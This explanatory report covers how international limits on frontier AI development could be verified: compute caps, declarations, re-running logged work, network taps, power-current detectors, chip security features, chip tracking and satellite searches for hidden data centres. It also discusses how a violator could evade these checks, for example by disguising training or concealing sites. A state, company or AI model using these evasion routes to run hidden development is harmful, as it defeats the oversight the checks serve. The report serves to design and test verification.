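# Verifying limits on AI development: what can stay hidden, and what a refusal to be checked means

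## What would limits on AI development restrict, and what does verifying them require?

A limit on AI development is a rule about how capable an AI system a company or state may build, how fast, or by what means. Most proposals cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some supporters worry mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or about an arms race between great powers. Others fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Restraint means keeping to an agreed limit. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party does so. Enforcement is the separate step of responding to a breach.

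As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development exists. In November the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of development. AI companies' commitments are voluntary.

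### What goes into a more capable model

Progress in AI depends on compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems), algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and data. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model. The distinction between training and inference is not always clear, because developers keep training a model after the first long run, a stage known as post-training. The *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence, also notes that most chips that run AI can train it. The hardware alone therefore does not show whether an owner who claims to be only running old models is telling the truth.

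The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a US national project could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the run behind GPT-4, which puts that 2023 model at about 2 × 10²⁵. Analysts compare different makes of hardware by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after an Nvidia chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Sixteen H100s working at half of peak speed would take about two weeks to perform 10²² FLOP and four years to perform 10²⁴. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips. If each matched an H100, Colossus would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, again at half of peak speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports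 that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

That bulk is the main reason most verification proposals start with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are hard to copy and easy to count, and that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. A verifier can therefore look for physical objects and has only a few factories to watch.

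Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, though, because algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap can, after three years, train a model that would take 27 times the cap to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

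### The kinds of limit on offer

A cap on training compute is the oldest of the current proposals and the simplest to write down. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A verifier has to know where the chips are and whether anyone has used enough of them, for long enough, to exceed the cap. The cap applies before anyone knows what the model can do, which its supporters count as an advantage. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that once such a model exists, governments must control every running copy as well as all further training.

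A ceiling on capability directly restricts what people fear. OpenAI proposed such a ceiling on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, the first of which would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested perplexity as one common measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A score of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. A verifier must know that the model being tested is the one the developer really uses, not a weaker substitute. Scher and Thiergart (2024) also warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About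 AI Development* that the science of evaluation is still young.

Better algorithms can make any cap on compute less effective, so some proposals also ban research that would advance AI capabilities or weaken verification ("restricted research"). Verifying such a ban requires finding out what people are working on, and much of that work leaves little physical trace.

A milder limit is to delay using a new model to build its successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build future models, except for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US Congress to require 60 to 90 days, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. The delay is meant to give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on its successor. To check compliance, an outsider would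 need to know when training ended and how the company's staff then used a model that nobody outside has seen. Delaying a public release is a different measure, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count as slowing development, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

Finally, a party may keep all its chips but agree to use fewer of them to make models stronger, leaving the rest to serve customers or do safety research. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. This makes the limit easier to accept, but it also means that a modest shift slows development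 only modestly. Verifying such a limit requires continually checking what known chips are doing, which is called workload verification.

### Why a willing party may still break a limit

Suppose two parties, A and B, have agreed on a limit, and each can keep it or secretly break it. In the table below, A's number comes first, and a higher number is a better outcome. The numbers are invented to illustrate a case in which both parties most prefer that both keep the limit, and each fares worst when it alone keeps it.

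| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A could see B keeping the limit, A would keep it too, since 4 is more than 3. If A cannot see this and puts the chance that B keeps the limit at *p*, keeping it is worth 4*p* to A on average, and breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping the limit is therefore better for A only if *p* is above two thirds. At 60% confidence, A breaks an agreement that it sincerely wants, and B has reason to expect this because it can do the same calculation. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational for the two governments only if each is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained.

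Suppose verification lets each side catch a breach in time with probability *d*, and a side that catches one drops the limit too, leaving both with 2. The lone keeper can now expect 2*d* instead of 0, and the secret breaker 3 − *d* instead of 3. The confidence that A needs falls to (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − *d*), which is 40% when half of all breaches are caught and about 10% when nine in ten are. So imperfect checks can greatly reduce the confidence needed between parties who would rather have the limit than not.

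Verification has to be better when a party would rather cheat. If secretly breaking the limit is worth 5 instead of 3, cheating is the better choice even against a partner who is certain to keep the limit, unless the chance of timely detection, *d*, is above one third. (Cheating is worth 5 − 3*d*, compared with 4 for keeping the limit.) Nobody outside a government can be sure which of these tables matches its leaders' preferences.

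Estimates also differ on how bad it is to hold back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk likewise puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind American work, for instance by learning from the outputs of American models. On that view, a slowdown by the leader also slows the follower, so the 0 in the table is too low for the United States. The argument gives no reason to raise the figure for China, which is the follower. If the American figure is 1 instead, the confidence needed without any verification drops from two thirds to one half.

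### Are the declarations correct, and are they complete?

Verification usually begins with declarations, in which each party reports its chips, sites, workloads or projects to a verifying body. Nuclear inspectors check whether such declarations are correct and complete, and the same two tests apply to AI. If a state accurately describes ten data centres but omits an eleventh, its declaration is correct but incomplete. A declaration that lists all eleven is complete, but it is incorrect if it says that one data centre only serves customers when that centre is training a new model.

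Checking whether a declaration is correct requires different evidence from checking whether it is complete. To check correctness, inspectors can visit the declared sites, count chips, install cameras and compare records with what the machines do. These inspections can't reveal undeclared sites. To check completeness, a verifier needs an independent estimate of the total number of chips, such as one based on factory and sales records, to compare with the number declared. Any chips unaccounted for may be broken, lost, smuggled or hidden. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and which a violator can split into many small sites that work together on one training run.

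Voluntary declarations are not enough on their own. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, whatever it declares, and think this suspicion could undermine an entire agreement. Declarations about models and research are even harder to check, because there are no factory records to compare them with. Even if a company truthfully describes every model on its list, an outsider will have few ways to tell whether the list is complete.

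Not all of the tools are ready either. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development, although inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that access of any kind carries a risk, because even basic facts such as where chips are, or how many there are, can reveal other things a state wants to keep secret.

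### Missed breaches, false accusations and time

A verifier can miss a breach or accuse a party that has kept the limit. Making a check more sensitive usually reduces the first error but increases the second, and when violations are rare, many of the alarms will be false. If a check catches 90% of violators in a year and wrongly flags 5% of compliant parties, and one party in twenty cheats, slightly more than half of all alarms are false. In the terms of the table above, a false alarm that the other side believes is as destructive as a real breach, because the other side drops the limit in response and both end up with 2. It is therefore better to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate than as proof of a breach, and investigating takes time.

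Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from the start of a breach to a dangerous capability. It may be short, and within it the other parties must detect the breach, confirm it, decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP and that a covert project (AI development that breaks a limit and is kept secret from the other parties) has 5,000 H100e running at half of peak speed. Training takes about fifteen months, so a check that takes a year to find the project leaves three months to respond. Algorithmic progress makes an unchanged verification system less effective every year. If algorithms improve by the factor of three that Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips need only five months, and the same check finds the project seven months after training ends.

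Breakout time also depends on what hardware the agreement lets countries keep. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with chips already installed could move fast if it openly defied a limit, whereas rebuilding after a worldwide dismantling of chips and chip factories might take a decade or more. Their proposal still lets countries keep chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

### The two most detailed proposals

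The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The draft forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of models that predate the agreement is capped at 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. As computed above, a cluster at that limit would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research, with compliance checked through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and monitored training runs may use only methods from an approved list. Enforcement starts with diplomacy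 and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a violator's project. Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also acknowledged that the political will was missing, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets.

AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the project, explains that the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, trace 98.5% of existing chips, by the project's estimate, and move them to licensed data centres that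 each side's auditors can inspect. Training stops for a time, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains, and then resumes under a shared capability ceiling that both countries raise in step. It stops again in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans, and superintelligence follows in 2040. The plan does not aim for the longest possible halt because the forecasters expect agreements to decay, hidden projects to advance and dangerous training to need ever less hardware. A weakness in this reasoning is their modelling of covert projects, about which their *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty.

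The two plans disagree most sharply over research. MIRI's draft would stop the most dangerous kinds, while Plan A would have frontier developers publish their methods so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and enforce the rules more easily. A critic in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research will probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, at which point controls on large data centres would no longer help. Replies pointed to Plan A's measures to slow algorithmic progress, and one Plan A author argued that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Publishing methods would help verification by giving inspectors something to compare a declared workload against, but it would also make those methods available to covert projects.

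## What can be hidden inside a data centre that inspectors know about?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. Workload verification, which means showing that the chips at a declared site did what their operator says and nothing else, is therefore much harder than counting those chips.

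*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Did it comply with the rules? Did known data centres also do large-scale work that nobody declared? Do hidden data centres exist? The first three concern known sites. A violator needs only one weak point, so the chance of catching a breach is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it. For example, a perfect safety test of a declared model is of little use if the same site was secretly training another.

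The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record network traffic
- physical sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

In principle, any one layer could answer all four questions, so a violator would have to get past every layer in use. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that violators could probably get around the three technical layers until research made substantial progress. The other three could start with little preparation, because large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. These three layers work less well when a violator needs fewer people or those people are more loyal, and AI that automates engineering work reduces the number needed.

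All six are meant for large-scale work, which the paper defines as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Smaller violations can go undetected because they fall within the margin of error.

### Fixing the record, then checking a sample

Most designs begin with the operator's own log of which model ran, on what inputs and when. The log contains customers' data and the model's parameters, so the operator won't simply hand it over. Instead, it gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short string computed from the data. Nobody can work out the record from its hash, but any change to the record would change the hash, so the operator can't substitute a different record if the verifier later asks for the original. However, a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, so the verifier can't use it to detect a record that was false from the start.

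The verifier therefore picks some records at random, and trusted machines repeat the work. For inference, they give the same input to the same model and compare the outputs. For training, they run the declared code and data from one checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model's parameters) and check whether this produces the next one. The parties control what information leaves these machines, so that the verifier can learn whether the work passed the check without learning the parties' secrets.

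Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true record, so the chance that all *n* are true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete design, gives these values:

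| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so checking 3,000 records works as well for a site that handles ten billion requests a day as for one that handles a million. But a tiny fraction of a huge site's work is still a lot of computing. If 100,000 H100e run at half of peak speed for a year, 0.1% of their work is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than MIRI's draft treaty allows for any new training run. A single audit of 300 records would miss falsification on that scale about three times in four. Auditing 300 records every month would raise the chance of detection to 97% over the year, but by then the work might be finished.

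These figures hold only if the verifier chooses records at random, nobody can tamper with the records, and the test is reliable. If the operator can predict which records the verifier will choose, or rewrite them afterwards, the chance of detection can fall to zero however many the verifier checks, so the operator must hand over the hashes before the verifier chooses. If the test detects only half of the false records it examines, 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting a 1% falsification rate, instead of 95%.

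The test can also raise false alarms. If technical faults make 1% of honest records fail to reproduce, 300 checks will turn up at least one failure 95% of the time, just as they would at a site where 1% of the records are false. The formula also covers only work that is in the log, so however many records inspectors check, they need other evidence to find a job that left no record.

A successful re-run shows that the declared computation produces the declared result, but the operator might not have obtained the result that way. Someone might construct a plausible training history to fit a finished model. Baker and colleagues discuss several safeguards, such as making the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data verifiably random, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw last. Researchers have done only limited testing of these safeguards. Randomising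 the data order also does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

Rounding can also stop a re-run from matching the original exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya argues that trusted machines can still reproduce inference exactly if the operator logs the type of hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using an emulator not yet built for speed. At the end of 2026, exact re-running is a proof of concept for inference and less mature for training.

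Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the trusted machines. They let an operator convince a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data in it. The proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. This matters less if the operator proves only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips devoted to such proofs, in a fleet of 200,000, could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rules. The remaining difficulty is again rounding, because nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the exact arithmetic of AI chips inside such a proof.

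### Recording and limiting traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Taps between chips would reveal the most, but the data there flows at terabytes a second through proprietary connections, which manufacturers would have to redesign. Between servers the rate is closer to 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample the traffic or analyse it as it passes. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of showing from the captured data that the chips ran only the declared program.

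A simpler option is to tap the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for this. It first cleans up each message's timing and address information, where an operator could otherwise hide data. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy of what the verifier receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sends nothing else. The verifier later selects some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the original data to be re-run in a secure facility.

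This design is attractive because neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Glass is much easier to inspect than electronics. Cankaya notes in a draft that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Combined with re-running, such a tap can show whether the traffic across the boundary matches the declared work. It makes the results of secret work hard to get out of the site, provided that guards and inspections rule out any other connection, but it doesn't directly stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for the traffic of customers using a finished model, and left judging whether the work is permitted to other parts of the system. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

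Verifiers can limit traffic instead of recording it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering customers (inference) requires much less. Scher and colleagues therefore list limits on the speed of connections between chips as one way to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that a pod, a block of closely connected server racks, can serve its customers with less than ten gigabits a second.

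A limit at the edge of the pod would hamper training across many pods, but not training inside one. A pod of 300 H100e at half of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven weeks, so a treaty with a ceiling that low also needs checks inside the pod. If no available check gives enough assurance, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices to continually confirm that they stay off.

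### Why a slow leak may not matter

Tapping the cables achieves little if data can leave another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Sealing a building against every such route is very expensive. MIRI argues that it is also unnecessary, because a slow enough leak is of little use to a violator. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. Synchronised training across several sites needs a far faster connection than that.

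MIRI estimates that enclosures, jamming equipment and sensors that limit data leaks to a few kilobits a second would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers they surround. The estimate is based on three weeks of desk research rather than a trial, and it assumes guards and unannounced inspections.

The argument is strongest for large things. A limit of five kilobits a second still allows 54 megabytes a day, enough for millions of words, so it would not stop a model's written answers or the description of a better algorithm from getting out. MIRI considers such rates nearly useless for secret inference spread across machines, especially if inspectors also wipe the computers' memory periodically, but that claim needs testing more than the arithmetic does.

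The same tolerance does not extend to the operator's secrets. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter in the room where the verifier's machines examine a company's models and customer data. The room can be as small as three server racks, which makes strict protection more practical there.

### Power and other physical measurements

Physical sensors can reveal work that the operator left out of the log. The verifier measures how much the chips did in total and checks whether the declared work accounts for it. Suppose that 1,000 chips were active for 100 hours, but the declared jobs, run efficiently, needed only 60,000 chip-hours. The operator then has to explain the other 40,000 chip-hours, which may have gone to secret training or been wasted by badly written software.

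Inspectors cannot easily tell how much computation a data centre has done, because a power meter does not count operations. Baker and colleagues report that chips can work at anything from below 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task and the software. A verifier can assume that the operator works efficiently, estimate operations from power use, or compare the detailed pattern of each job with what it should look like. Each approach leaves a margin of error that could hide a small project.

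The third approach did well in a recent test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was trained only on permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

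The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At the same false alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so it isn't a reliable estimate. A verifier looking for large training runs could also ignore alarms that only a few chips raise. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

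The more worrying weakness is the reference recording that the detector learns from. If the recording is incomplete in certain ways, or if training was running when inspectors made it, the detector can miss hidden training while raising no alarm on honest work, so nothing looks wrong. With one incomplete reference, it missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can expose some of these failures, but not all, by running known training and checking whether the alarm goes off.

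Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, used labelled examples to teach detectors to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy on families of models that were new to the detector, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. Some disguises reduced detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, some reduced it to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test restored it to at least 98%.

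Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not reveal which model was running or what it was for. Baker and colleagues consider this distinction too coarse to settle any of their four questions by itself. It would be more useful for enforcing a plain ban on training at a site than for enforcing a rule about which models may run there.

### Features built into chips

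Chips could provide the most direct evidence, using two existing features. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing hides data even from the machine's owner while an agreed program processes it, and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Together, these features could generate certificates showing that a particular model came from particular code and data. To stop an operator from deleting a certificate unnoticed, the chip could keep a tamper-resistant count of how many it has issued.

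Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers usable today, on a limited scale, for work that is not very sensitive. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential material.

Rival governments would need much stronger protection. Their intelligence services would have good reason to attack the chips, and one side may not trust the company that designed them or the factory that made them. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some faults with new software, but usually not faults in the hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.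 The certificates prove nothing if a violator has broken the security feature, and they don't cover chips that lack it.

A more ambitious version would prevent chips from running without permission. This would turn a verification tool into an enforcement tool, and whoever controlled the permissions could abuse them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

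### How long would it take to build?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions for verification. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small, scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover too. The report's proposals should therefore also work under easier conditions.

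Under these assumptions, states could not have verified compliance with rules about computation in data centres in 2025, but could do so after five years of serious effort. According to the report, verification of AI in weapons would remain limited even then. The report estimates that devices outside the chips could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, even if manufacturers and governments agreed on them.

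Harack and colleagues describe two designs for checking work without revealing it. One uses confidential computing features that chips already have, and the other uses new network devices and secure enclosures. In both, the operator first hashes its records so that any changes can be detected, and later sends the underlying data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the parties built and guard together. Tests run there without either side seeing the other's secrets. States could run both designs at once, so that a flaw in one would not undermine the other.

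The estimate of several months covers only the devices. A neutral data centre, inspections of existing hardware and protection against state hackers would all take time, and according to the report, there are many open questions about the cost and difficulty of the network design. Nearly a year and a half later, the technical work described above still consists of designs, small experiments and limited uses of existing features. The estimate assumed a focused effort, and no government has announced one, so this doesn't refute it.

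The field has been small but is growing. About 40 people attended the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

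### Objections to the near-term designs

Cankaya published the working draft to invite criticism. One commenter objected that exact re-running would force operators to freeze all their software, since a single unpredictable component can change the result. The commenter argued that this would slow down both honest and forbidden work and give everyone a reason to move to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

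Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem and suggests starting with checks on inference, relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. This leaves a serious gap in an agreement that limits training, because a forbidden model would already exist by the time of the audit.

Two commenters also questioned the draft's account of deterrence. The draft assumes that a violator wants to stay hidden, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The commenters pointed out that this works only if an alarm is good evidence of cheating. Under the draft, AI models would judge whether a permitted model served a forbidden purpose, and these judgements will produce false alarms. After enough of them, the verifier may start to dismiss real ones. Cankaya proposes measuring typical errors in advance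 and agreeing on a procedure for investigating alarms, but the draft does not define the procedure. This seems to be the most important unanswered objection, and better recording equipment would not resolve it.

The design might rule out training across several data centres, since data leaving one site could go to unmonitored machines. Cankaya suggested monitoring each site separately, requiring its incoming and outgoing traffic to be explained, and taking random samples from the fibres between sites. Cankaya also expects future data centres to be so large that developers will probably not need to spread the main stage of training over several. Harack and colleagues assume the opposite, which is safer for a treaty because a violator may choose scattered sites even when a single large one would be more efficient.

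The last objection was that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier does not know about. Cankaya accepted this and said the system would also need chip tracking. The draft does not cover chip tracking, which Cankaya considers a more political than technical problem.

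## How much computing power could be kept undeclared?

A party can avoid even good checks at declared sites by not declaring some of its chips. A verifier can look for those chips by tracking every chip from the factory or by searching the country for buildings that might hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain feasible because the verifier deals with each chip individually. But a violation that needs less compute can be hidden in a smaller site, which is harder to tell from an ordinary building, so the verifier has more buildings to rule out.

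### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a plant could install cameras, count components at several stages of production, and check that workers destroy defective chips, so that no working chip leaves as scrap. Each firm that handled a chip afterwards would document the transfer, and a central registry would record the chip's owner and location. Inspectors would then check that a random sample of the chips registered at declared data centres were actually there.

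Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for new chips, since governments could halt production in the worst case. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. They set aside law, commerce and sovereignty, and don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. To do that, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's, because China has its own chip industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have supplied the equivalent of about 904,000 H100 chips.

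Chips might also report their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state, and estimated in 2024 that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop.

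Chips sold before any agreement are a bigger problem, because nobody tracked them from the start. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

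Sales and customs records can help to close the gap, but sellers can disguise what they ship. Smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to press reports cited in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million. According to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), such chips are often buried in large orders covering many products and vendors. In September, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments that had reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about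 $13.4 million, or fewer than 450 chips at $30,000 each. Such records can prove particular cases, but they give little idea of the total.

### Looking for buildings

The largest AI data centres are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one in Nebraska holds about 199,000 H100e and has 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI bases such estimates on satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of power use based on cooling equipment. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. The generators may be some distance from the chips. For example, xAI put turbines for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi.

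Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it changes with size:

| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
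| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

Cooling towers help identify the largest of these sites because small buildings rarely have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested an automated classifier on satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a detection threshold. Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images, but nobody in the sample was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape detection if their owners actively concealed them, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

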